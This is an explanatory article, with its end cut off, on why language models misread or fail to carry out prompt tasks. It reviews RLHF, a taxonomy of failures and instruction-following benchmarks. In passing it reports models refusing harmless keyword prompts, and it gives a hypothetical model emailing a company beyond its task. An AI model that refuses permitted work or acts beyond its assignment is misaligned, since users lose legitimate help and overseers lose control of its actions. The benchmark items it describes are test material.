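# Why Large Language Models Misread the Tasks Set in Prompts

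## What a prompt asks, and the ways an answer can miss it

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each word or word fragment (token) in its vocabulary is to come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The text a person supplies is the prompt, and most prompts set a task, such as translating a letter, finding the bug in a function or saying which of two contracts is cheaper. Usually the model does that task, well or badly. Sometimes it does a different one, such as rewriting a paragraph when the user only wanted to know whether it contained mistakes. In the output, such an error can look just like several others that have different causes and remedies.

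### How a text predictor comes to follow instructions

Predicting the next token does not by itself make a model do as it is told. A model trained only on web pages may continue the line "Recommend a book about bees" with another request of the same sort, because lists of requests are common on web pages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described this mismatch and a way to reduce it. They worked at OpenAI on the model GPT-3 with about 40 hired contractors, in three steps:

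1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced between four and nine answers to each of a further set of prompts, and contractors ranked them. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Training reduces the quantity −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where a is the answer the contractor preferred, b is the other one, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is small when a scores well above b.
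3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

Contractors preferred answers from the resulting 175-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the full-sized GPT-3.

The score in step 2 reflects the judgment of someone who didn't write the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, and they acknowledged that a contractor's reading could differ from what the user meant. The reward therefore goes to answers that fit a plausible reading, and the least clear prompts, for which a clarifying question might be the best reply, tend to drop out of the data. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*,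 Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that ranking single replies also favors answers over clarifying questions, because an annotator comparing the two cannot see what the question would have led to and may prefer the answer even when it assumes too much.

OpenAI has since made a version of this habit into policy. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. (The company last revised the document in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.) This is surely the right default for most requests, but it works badly for users whose requests only look typical.

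### What belongs to the task

In an invented example, a user sends a fifty-page safety review of a ferry operator with the request "Summarise this report in three bullet points for someone who has not read it; do not name the company."

The *task specification* is everything the prompt states or implies about what a correct answer must be. A *constraint* is one checkable requirement within it, such as the three bullet points or the ban on the name. An *implied requirement* is one that the prompt doesn't state but a competent reader can infer. For example, the summary should spell out abbreviations that the review defines on page 2, because its reader has not seen that page. It should probably also leave out the name of the operator's best-known ship, because anyone could use it to look up the owner.

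*Intent* is the task the user wants done, whether or not the prompt fully conveys it. The user may want a summary for a nervous investor that covers legal exposure, or one for a passenger. The prompt fits both and doesn't show which one the user means, which is an example of *underspecification*. Whether a detail counts as implied or missing is a matter of judgement, and reasonable people will differ over the ship's name.

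A model can also infer too much from a prompt. OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, but forbids them to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. A model that read the review and then emailed the ferry operator about its fire doors would have gone beyond its task, even if the email served a good cause.

### Five failures

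Suppose the user wanted a summary, but the model returns three bullet points on what the operator ought to repair. Even if the advice is excellent, this is *misreading*, which means acting on a task that differs from what the prompt states or clearly implies. The term describes only the model's behaviour, not its inner comprehension. The model would also be misreading the prompt if it mistook the audience and wrote three bullets for a board member who knows the review thoroughly, full of unexplained references to "the section 4 issue".

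Now suppose the bullets summarise the review fairly, for an outsider, but the last one names the company. The model seems to have aimed at the right task and missed one requirement, so this is an *execution failure*. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors use separate yes-or-no labels for whether an answer failed to follow the correct instruction or task and whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the *Model Spec*. Its example of misunderstanding is a model that deletes all the files when the user says "clean up my desktop"; its execution errors include wrong medication dosages. The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because nobody can tell from one answer that names the company whether the model never included the ban in its working version of the task or lost it while writing.

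An answer can also fail because of the model's *lack of ability*. If the review's main finding is in stability calculations that the model cannot follow, the summary will miss it however carefully the user words the request.

With *missing information*, the prompt lacks something the model needs to answer correctly. For example, the user may have forgotten to attach the review, or attached two, so that "this report" could mean either. The model can then get the right answer only by luck. It can make matters worse by confidently summarising one of the files, when asking a question or stating an assumption would serve the user better.

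The last case is *conflicting instructions*. The firm that runs the service may have placed a standing instruction before every conversation, telling the model to open each summary with the client's name. The model cannot obey both that instruction and a user who asks it to leave the name out. OpenAI's rule ranks an application's developer above its user, so an answer that names the client is correct, although it will look like disobedience to the user. If the user had asked for the name in one message and forbidden it in a later one, the later message would take precedence.

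Errors caused by conflicting instructions partly overlap with the other kinds, however. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) sorted three models' failures under conflicting instructions by examining their reasoning traces, the text each model wrote while working towards its answer. Some traces omitted or misstated a relevant instruction. Others stated the instructions correctly but gave priority to the wrong one. In a third group, the trace reached the correct decision but the final answer did not follow it. The most common kind of failure varied with the model, the task and the length of the conversation. The first kind is a form of misreading and the third is an execution failure, so only the second, giving priority to the wrong instruction, is specific to conflicts.

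Vinay (2025) classifies these failures differently. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* lists fifteen and treats ambiguous prompts, conflicting instructions and "failure to follow task constraints" as separate. The last category covers both a model that drifts towards another objective and one that reasons correctly but gets the format wrong, although the two probably need different remedies. Vinay also notes that when a model settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous prompt, people often misdiagnose the resulting mistake as poor reasoning.

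### Reading and execution as probabilities

A short formula, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, use to analyse long exchanges, separates the contribution of reading from that of execution:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over every possible intent I.

C is the context, which is all the text in the model's input. R is a response, and I is a reading of the prompt, meaning a task the user might have in mind. P(I | C) is the probability that the model arrives at reading I from context C, and P(R | I) is the probability that it produces response R given that reading.

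Suppose the model correctly interprets the ferry request 70% of the time and, when it does, meets every requirement 90% of the time. If a wrong interpretation never produces an acceptable answer, the success rate is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. A developer who improves only the model's summarising can raise this to at most 70%, whereas perfect interpretation would raise it to 90% with no change in summarising. Wrong interpretations do sometimes produce acceptable answers by luck. If that happens one time in five, it adds 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percentage points, to the original 63%.

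The formula assumes that the response depends on the context only through the inferred intent. Without that assumption, the first factor would be P(R | I, C) rather than P(R | I). The assumption is false if "intent" means just the instruction, since a summary also depends on the review, so I has to include the material to work on. Even then the assumption can fail, because a model may do the same task worse in a longer or messier context. Kariyappa and Suh found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed modestly more often on their safety tasks as they put more unrelated conversation between the two conflicting instructions. In most of the failures, the trace had the right decision and the answer departed from it. If the traces are a fair guide, the model had read the task correctly in those cases, and the extra text still made its answers worse. The formula is best treated as a way to keep track of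 errors, and it does not show that a model works in two stages.

### Telling the failures apart

Three simple tests help, though none is decisive alone.

One way to detect a misreading is to ask the model to restate the task. If it restates the ferry request as "recommend safety improvements", the misreading is obvious. A correct restatement is less conclusive. Kariyappa and Suh gave Gemma-4-31B-IT a standing instruction to answer only in English, and later a message asking for French. With one unrelated exchange in between, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time, and with eight it never did. Yet when they asked it only whether the message conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right. So a model can give the correct reading when asked for it and still not act on it in ordinary use.

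Another test is to supply the complete specification, writing out who the reader is, what the summary is for and which names to leave out. If the answers are now right, the model already had the ability. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 averaged 92.7% when it received whole instructions at once and 48.5% when the same instructions arrived in pieces. If the answers are still wrong, the more likely cause is execution or ability, and trying the same request on a two-page review may show which. The test cannot show whether the model misread the original prompt or the prompt lacked information. That depends on whether a competent reader could have inferred the added wording.

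Another test is to change one fact in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. For example, a tester can replace "has not read it" with "wrote it" and keep the rest of the prompt the same. If the answer should change but doesn't, that is evidence that the model was not acting on that phrase. Such paired prompts are a standard tool for studying unstated conditions. Since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the tester needs to run each version several times.

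For the ferry request, one would expect roughly these outcomes:

| Failure | Restated task | Complete specification | One change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Often wrong | Often repairs the answer | Answer ignores the change, or applies it to the wrong task |
| Execution failure | Right | Helps little | Answer moves, but still breaks a requirement |
| Lack of ability | Usually right | Helps little | A simpler report brings success |
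| Missing information | Names the gap or fills it with a guess | Repairs the answer | Adding the missing detail brings success |
| Conflicting instructions | May mention only one of the two | Helps if it says which instruction wins | Removing one instruction brings success |

### An early experiment, and what has changed

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) is the best-known early use of the third test. It changed the instruction and kept the material fixed. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 prompt templates for the task of deciding whether one passage implies another. Some stated the task properly ("Are we justified in saying that…?"). Some set a related task, such as judging whether the second passage paraphrases the first, and some an unrelated one, such as saying whether the text was sports news. Others added an irrelevant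 remark about boiling bonito flakes, or no words at all. The models ranged from ALBERT (235 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion) and included the T0 family, which had been trained on hundreds of written instructions but none for this task.

When the models had labelled examples to learn from, they learned as fast with the irrelevant remark as with a proper instruction. The examples may explain this, because they reveal the task by themselves, and a person might also learn to disregard a silly instruction after thirty of them. That explanation doesn't apply to T0++, the T0 version with the broadest training, because it was given no examples. When the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical, T0++ scored 78% on the question of implication, the same as with a proper instruction. It would have scored 52.7% if it had been judging grammar. This is misreading in the sense used above,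 because the model did a task that the prompt had not set. The misreading doesn't show in the accuracy figure, because the answers were scored on implication.

Webson and Pavlick considered two other explanations. Some models scored near chance whatever the prompt, which could have been because they lacked the ability to do the task, so Webson and Pavlick relied mainly on the runs with examples. The models could not have been ignoring the prompts altogether, because most did much worse when the template contained no words. Without examples, T0++ was the only model whose scores differed reliably between proper instructions and every other kind of template.

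Five years later, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran a more direct version on five sizes of the model Qwen3.5. They gave each model the same question under an ordinary instruction and under an altered one, which required an incorrect option, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the right number. They then counted how often the model gave the same answer under both instructions. They included only questions it had answered correctly under the ordinary instruction, which largely rules out lack of ability. On a set of school science questions, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, repeated its answer 80% of the time, and the 2-billion model 92%. The rate was 36% at 4 billion, 20% at 9 billion, and 0.5% at 27 billion.

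The two experiments measure slightly different things, since an instruction to choose a wrong option is much harder to overlook than an odd question about grammar. Still, a 27-billion-parameter model from 2026 mostly follows the altered instruction, whereas in 2021 even GPT-3, more than six times as large, learned as well from an irrelevant remark as from a real instruction. Wording still matters, and the 4-billion model's rate on the science questions had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across three phrasings of the instruction. A larger model does not always do better, either. On one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model gave the ordinary answer instead of the doubled one 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the 9-billion model.

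## Understanding an instruction but failing to carry it out

A model that picks a wrong option because it was instructed to has evidently understood the instruction. But everyday prompts often set several requirements at once, and a model can understand all of them and still break two or three. These execution failures are easy to count when the requirements are mechanical. They are so common that anyone looking for misreadings has to exclude them first.

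### Letting a program do the marking

The usual starting point is IFEval, a test that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. Each of its 541 prompts sets a writing task and adds one to three constraints from a list of 25 types, such as a minimum number of words or a word that must appear three times. A short program checks each constraint, so nobody has to judge the quality of the answer.

Programs mark answers much more strictly than language models do. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) extended IFEval to as many as ten compatible constraints per prompt. Programs passed 21.3% of GPT-4o's answers as meeting all ten constraints, while GPT-4o itself passed 65.7%. But programs can also reject correct answers. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) recounts that IFEval's creators found their checks doing this, for example when a model had put the required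 phrase in bold, and added a second, looser check.

A more serious limit for studying misreading is that IFEval checks only the constraints, not the task itself. If a prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well, a model that writes 400 words on the history of the mattress passes. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model did what the user wanted, and a low score can come from constraints the model misread or from constraints it understood but broke.

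### Ten versions of one request

By 2025 the best models had nearly exhausted IFEval, and GPT-5 scored 95.9%. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, asked whether such scores survive small changes to the prompt. Their test, IFEval++, adds nine "cousins" to each of the 541 prompts, three of each of these kinds:

- *Rephrasing* changes the wording and nothing else.
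- *Distractor addition* appends a compatible constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the marking ignores.
- *Reconfiguration* alters a value, so that "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". If the constraint has no value to alter, as with a required file format, the cousin sets a new task that calls for the same format.

A language model wrote the cousins. GPT-5-mini, which had the marking code in its prompt, then screened out faulty ones. In a trial, it caught 898 of 900 prompts with planted errors.

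The measure, reliable@k, is the share of sets of k prompts in which the model passes every prompt. With k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. GPT-5 did best, falling from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on reliable@10, a relative drop of 18.3%. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worst, falling from 58.0% to 22.2%, the 61.8% drop reported in the paper's abstract.

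Much of the 61.8% drop comes from requiring the model to pass all ten prompts, so it doesn't mean that the model failed 61.8% of the altered prompts. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. The same calculation with the small Qwen3 model's own pass rate gives 0.4%. Both models passed all ten more often than this, so their failures must cluster on particular requests.

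Rephrased prompts give the clearest evidence of how many of these failures are misreadings, because the wording changes but the required answer stays the same. Rephrasing also caused the fewest failures. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of sets, compared with 88.7% for reconfigured prompts and 86.5% for prompts with distractors. For Llama 3.3 70B, the most reliable open model, the figures were 88.9%, 80.6% and 80.0%. Dong and colleagues suggest that distractors and new values make the answer harder to plan and execute. In some cases the constraint itself is harder to meet, since "around 450 words" is a narrower target than "at least 400".

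Even some of the failures that follow rephrasing are probably not misreadings. New wording leads to a new draft, which may have 395 words where the old one had 405, and so fall on the other side of a 400-word limit. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues changed only the number in 48 length constraints. A change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail. A model that understood the first limit would be unlikely to misread the second.

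When Dong and colleagues drew three answers per prompt and counted a prompt as passed if any of them met the constraints, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B's single-answer score. A model that consistently misread the task would not recover so easily, although one that alternated between two readings might. But part of the outcome seems to be fixed before the answer begins. Dong and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt. Given one prompt that the model went on to follow and one that it didn't, the classifier identified the one the model followed about 76% of the time. The models' stated confidence was hardly better than chance. The early signal might reflect a misreading, or just a difficult prompt. Nobody asked the models to restate their tasks, so the share of misreadings in IFEval++ remains unknown. Judging by the numbers,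 my best guess is that it is small for the strongest models.

### Up to twelve constraints at once

IFEval's prompts contain at most three constraints. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) raises the number step by step from 1 to 12. It covers 15 models and 36 types of constraint, with 369,753 individual checks, all done by program. A typical prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight letters and with "solar", "carbon" and "wind" somewhere in it. Vasileva drew the constraints at random, shuffled their order and threw out combinations that no text could satisfy.

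Suppose there are m prompts with k constraints each, and let s(i, j) be 1 if answer i meets constraint j and 0 if it doesn't. Vasileva's two main measures are then:

- per-constraint rate = (1/mk) × Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j), the share of all constraints that the answers meet
- all-constraints rate = (1/m) × Σᵢ Πⱼ s(i, j), the share of answers that meet every constraint

With one constraint per prompt, the per-constraint rate and the all-constraints rate are the same, at about 71% across the 15 models. As constraints are added, the average per-constraint rate declines gently. It closely follows the formula 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), where k is the number of constraints, so each extra constraint leaves the rate at about 92.2% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the average rates for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points. The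 all-constraints rate falls much faster. At eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of the individual constraints, but only 5.7% of answers met all eight. At twelve constraints, 1.4% of answers met all of them.

The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Per-constraint rate, 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Constraints at which fewer than half of answers pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
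| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 |

Some low scores were due more to the test's conditions than to the models. Most models had at most 4,096 tokens for reasoning and answer together. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth under that limit and second when Vasileva raised it to 16,384. The marking programs also made errors. Vasileva corrected most of the errors an audit found, but in puzzles that ask for a list in the right order, about 27% of the sampled failures were correct answers in a layout the program couldn't parse.

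The kind of constraint also matters. Models almost always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only requirement, but did so only 40% of the time over the whole test. They included required words 98% of the time when that was the only requirement, and 80% of the time over the whole test. Overall, compliance fell twice as fast for constraints on a text's structure as for constraints on its vocabulary.

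### Near misses, and what they reveal about comprehension

Vasileva's programs also give partial credit. If a prompt demands exactly 50 words, an answer of 48 fails but scores 0.96. Vasileva calls the average score minus the pass rate the *comprehension-maintenance gap*. A large gap is supposed to mean that the model understood the constraint but couldn't keep to it throughout the answer. For the requirement that no word appear twice, the average score was 78.6% and the pass rate 28.4%, a gap of 50 points. For reproducing a described scene as structured data, the gap was 0.2 points. Performance on constraints with larger gaps tended to drop more as other constraints were added.

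The name is too strong, though. A writer who had never seen the instruction to avoid the letter "k" would still produce a text in which nearly every letter was allowed, and so would get almost all of the partial credit. The same goes for a ban on long words, since most English words are short. For constraints like these, a large gap is just as compatible with a model that ignored the instruction as with one that understood it. The gap is better evidence of understanding when ordinary prose rarely comes close to meeting the constraint by accident, as with an exact word count.

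One prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts form a palindrome, so that the first sentence is as long as the seventh, the second as long as the sixth, and the third as long as the fifth. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted their words, noticed errors and revised. Its final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9, so it had understood the structure but missed two of the three pairs by one word each. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, which guaranteed matching counts.

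The program applied its rule correctly to both answers, but a user would surely prefer Claude's. A request for seven sentences arguably implies seven different ones, in which case Llama's answer missed a requirement that the program could not check. Similarly, when prompts asked for blocks of code, 82.4% of the answers that passed contained the markers that open and close a block but no code between them. A program can therefore fail a model that understood the task and pass one that took its wording too literally.

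A forced choice can also look like an oversight. In 444 additional prompts, Vasileva included constraints that contradict each other, such as a ban on a letter and a required word that contains it. Models included the required word in at least 73% of cases and almost always broke the ban. Someone who saw only the broken ban might conclude that the model had overlooked it.

### Do the failures multiply?

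Vasileva attributes the collapse to multiplication. If each constraint fails independently, the chance of meeting all of them is the product of the separate chances, which falls quickly as constraints are added. The pooled figures don't fit this explanation. At eight constraints, the average per-constraint success rate is 40.7%, so if failures were independent, all eight would be met about 0.08% of the time (0.407⁸). The actual rate is 5.7%, more than seventy times as high.

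Much of the discrepancy comes from averaging over unequal models. If one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets none, their average is 40%, and 0.4⁸ is 0.07%. But the first model meets all eight constraints 0.8⁸, or 17%, of the time, so the average success rate of the two models is about 8%. If we calculate the eighth power separately for each of Vasileva's 15 models and then average the results, we get about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that. This is well above 0.08% but still well below 5.7%.

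Differences in difficulty between constraints can have the same effect, but only if the easy ones tend to appear in the same prompts. Suppose a model meets easy constraints 70% of the time and hard ones 10%. If half the prompts contain eight easy constraints and the other half eight hard ones, 2.9% of answers pass. If every prompt contains four of each, practically none do. Vasileva's random draws alone would not group the easy constraints, but at eight constraints she had to discard about 82% of the combinations as impossible, which may have grouped some of them.

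Failures also tend to occur together. If a prompt asks for five sentences whose first letters spell a five-letter word, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails both constraints. Vasileva calls failures nearly independent because their average correlation across 601 pairs of constraints was only 0.067, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always fail together. But even a small correlation matters when a prompt has many constraints, since eight constraints form 28 pairs. In a simple statistical model where every pair has this correlation (a beta-binomial distribution), eight constraints that each have a 40.7% chance of being met are all met about 0.5% of the time, six times as often as if they were independent.

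Some answers fail as a whole, which bunches failures even more strongly. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts that they failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro left out the tags that should identify its final answer in more than half of its responses, so the program often graded its working notes as well. Over the whole test, Gemini met 42.1% of constraints and passed 39.4% of prompts outright, whereas Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% and passed only 12.4%.

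Multiplying the success rates for individual constraints isn't exact for the best model either. With six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of them, which would imply a 40% chance of meeting all six, but at least half of its answers did. Multiplication works better for GPT-4o in the test by Harada and colleagues. With ten constraints, GPT-4o met about 85% of them, which would imply a 20% chance of meeting all ten, close to the observed 21.3%. Multiplying is a reasonable rule of thumb for a single model, though it tends to underestimate how often the model meets every constraint.

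Constraints could make each other harder to follow even if failures were independent. The success rate per constraint fell from 71% to 41% as the number of constraints grew, whereas it would have stayed level if they had no effect on each other. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, attribute much of the usual decline to tension and conflict between instructions, which increase as more instructions are added. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, tested five models with up to 20 constraints and found that some combinations helped each other and some clashed. Vasileva found almost no clashing pairs, but she had removed the most obvious clashes in advance.

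Instructions can clash strongly with one another. According to Kutomanov, in Harada and colleagues' programming test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. One of the others required a licence notice, whose long sentences may well have broken the limit.

### Why 5,000 keywords can be easier than eight constraints

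IFScale, a test that Jaroslawicz and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how many instructions a model can follow at once. The model has to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words, and a program counts how many appear. Kutomanov reports that the best of the 20 models in the original test included 68% of the words when there were 500. Some reasoning models, such as o3, were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while other models, such as GPT-4.1, declined steadily. Most of the errors were omissions.

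Arize reran the test in May 2026 and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that this limit had risen a long way. Arize sells software for testing and monitoring AI applications, and the article promotes its product, but it first repeated the old test on three of the original models and got similar curves. The new models included all 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 then included about 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half the words at 5,000, and it refused many prompts, apparently because combinations of harmless words triggered a safety filter. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

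GPT-5.5 was the best model in both tests, but it included 99% of 5,000 keywords and met only 80% of Vasileva's constraints when there were eight. The difference is partly due to scoring. A report with 99% of the keywords is missing 50 of them and would fail a test that required them all. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Eliav in which answers had to follow every rule, with 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Once there were 80 rules, almost every answer from the five models broke at least one.

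The larger reason is that keyword constraints are unusually easy to satisfy. The model can work through the list and copy each word from the prompt. A word can go almost anywhere in the report, and once it is there, nothing the model writes later can undo it. An exact word count depends on the whole text, so every added sentence can break it, and correcting it may upset the paragraph count or the order of the sentences. In Vasileva's test, models included the required words 80% of the time, but with eight or more constraints they hit an exact number of characters less than 5% of the time.

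The keyword test doesn't measure capacity alone either, because fitting an awkward word into a coherent report takes some skill. Kutomanov therefore devised a task that doesn't require coherent text. The prompt gives a list of rules such as "replace *lake* with *stone*" and a stream of random nouns to apply them to. GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model, could follow about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, and about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing. There is almost nothing in this task to misinterpret, so the errors are very likely execution failures.

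Arize concludes that developers can now put thousands of instructions in a single file, but concedes that including keywords doesn't prove that a model will follow every kind of instruction. Vasileva's results justify that reservation, at least for the models of spring 2026. Still, a model that can find and use nearly all of 5,000 keywords in a prompt is unlikely to have overlooked one of eight constraints. When GPT-5.5 breaks a paragraph count in a prompt with seven other constraints, the most likely explanation is that it processed the number correctly but failed to produce that many paragraphs. Restating the number more clearly would probably not help much, and Vasileva found that asking models to plan first didn't help either.

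## When a familiar task replaces the one in the prompt

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. If the prompt has him ride out on Monday instead, no trick is needed, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up the horse has solved the famous riddle instead of the one in the prompt. This is a purer kind of misreading than any in the tests of multiple constraints, because the prompt states its task in full and the model does a better-known task that resembles it.

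*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles in this way, changing as little of the wording as possible. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on both versions with extended reasoning switched off. The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly, but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they had looked for a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main exception and usually gave a plain answer when one was enough.

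A hundred people did the reverse, scoring 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers threw out answers from participants who already knew the riddle, whereas the models had evidently seen many of the riddles in training. A person who knew the cowboy riddle well might also answer the altered version by mentioning the horse.

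### Altered puzzles and competition problems

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to 84 mathematics problems and 80 logic puzzles. The mathematics problems came from AIME, an American school competition, and the hardest level of MATH500, a standard test set. GPT-4o mini wrote five altered versions of each problem, o4-mini filtered them, and a person checked the rest, which left 84 of 1,100. Each alteration had to change the solution method, so swapping numbers didn't count. Each logic puzzle was one of ten classics with a premise changed to make the answer trivial.

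They ran each question 16 times per model. The table gives the share of wrong answers with reasoning off and on, meaning without and with a long reasoning trace before the answer:

| Model | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on | Altered AIME, off | Altered AIME, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 63% | 57% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35% | 62% | 57% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3 (off), R1 (on) | 46% | 49% | 54% | 60% |
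| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 34% | 48% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 47% | 49% | 53% |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B was wrong only 27% of the time on the original AIME problems. Reasoning usually helps with mathematics, but it made most of these models worse at the altered versions.

One of the puzzles shows how this can happen:

1. The standard puzzle, from the medieval mathematician Fibonacci, starts with one pair of newborn rabbits. A pair needs a month to mature and then produces another pair every month. The number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each the sum of the previous two.
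2. The altered puzzle makes the pair "permanently infertile". There are no births, so the number never changes.
3. A reasoning model considered this answer, dismissed it as trivial and decided that the pair must be *temporarily* infertile.
4. Temporary infertility is already part of the standard puzzle, because newborn rabbits can't breed yet. By changing one word, the model had turned the prompt back into the puzzle it knew, and it went on to compute the Fibonacci sequence.

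Another prompt included the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem". The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Jang and colleagues call this pattern *input distrust*. They also describe *interpretation overload*, in which the model keeps reinterpreting a plain condition, and *partial instruction attention*, in which it acts on only some of the conditions, typically the latest or most prominent. The rabbit trace arguably fits two of these patterns. As a remedy, Jang and colleagues propose restating the problem automatically.

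To see when a trace goes wrong, they compared each of its p paragraphs with two reference solutions, one to the familiar problem and one to the altered problem:

contamination ratio = (1/p) × Σᵢ 1[sim(rᵢ, familiar) > sim(rᵢ, altered)]

Here rᵢ is paragraph i, sim is a numerical measure of text similarity, and the bracket equals 1 when the paragraph is closer to the familiar solution and 0 otherwise. Accuracy barely fell until the ratio reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, later paragraphs were more contaminated than earlier ones, which suggests that the model often begins on the right task and drifts away from it.

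Jang and colleagues argue that the models understood the altered conditions and overrode them. They used GPT-4o mini to check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each trace contained a step like one in the correct solution. With reasoning on, 96% of Qwen3-32B's puzzle traces did, but only 38% of those ended in the right answer. One similar step is weak evidence that a model understood the conditions. Even if they are right, the failure still counts as misreading, because the models acted on the wrong task.

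The exact error rates may be unreliable, especially in mathematics, because three of the six altered problems that the paper prints with answers are faulty. The answer given for one is x = −1, which makes a denominator in the equation zero. The answer for another is 1/36, as the smallest value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. The third is to find the least possible a + b when b may be any number above 1, so no least value exists. If the other 78 problems have similar faults, some of the answers recorded as errors were correct.

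### Instructions that go against training

Models can also have habits that aren't tied to any one famous problem. People who write example answers for training usually aim for correct facts, tidy lists and well-commented code, so a request for the opposite is rare in the data. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse IFEval*, collected 1,012 such requests, half in English and half in Chinese. These are the eight types, with the English scores of two models:

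| Type of instruction | Example | o3 | Claude Opus 4 (reasoning on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Choose from four options that are all wrong | 57% | 30% |
| Intentional textual flaws | Put one typo in the first sentence, two in the second | 88% | 84% |
| Code without comments | Write a working command and explain nothing | 83% | 80% |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Give ten tips without lists or separate paragraphs | 68% | 47% |
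| Deliberately incorrect answers | Get exactly five of ten easy questions right | 79% | 90% |
| Instructional induction | Answer a question that only looks like a classic problem | 71% | 62% |
| Mid-turn modification | Ignore instructions that the same prompt withdraws | 85% | 61% |
| Counterfactual answering | Answer from a passage that contains a false statement | 82% | 85% |

Qwen3-235B-Instruct fell furthest in rank between the ordinary IFEval and this test, from 5th to 13th, followed by GPT-OSS-120B (4th to 9th) and Kimi K2 (8th to 12th). Claude Opus 4 without reasoning fell from 7th to 10th and o4-mini from 3rd to 5th.

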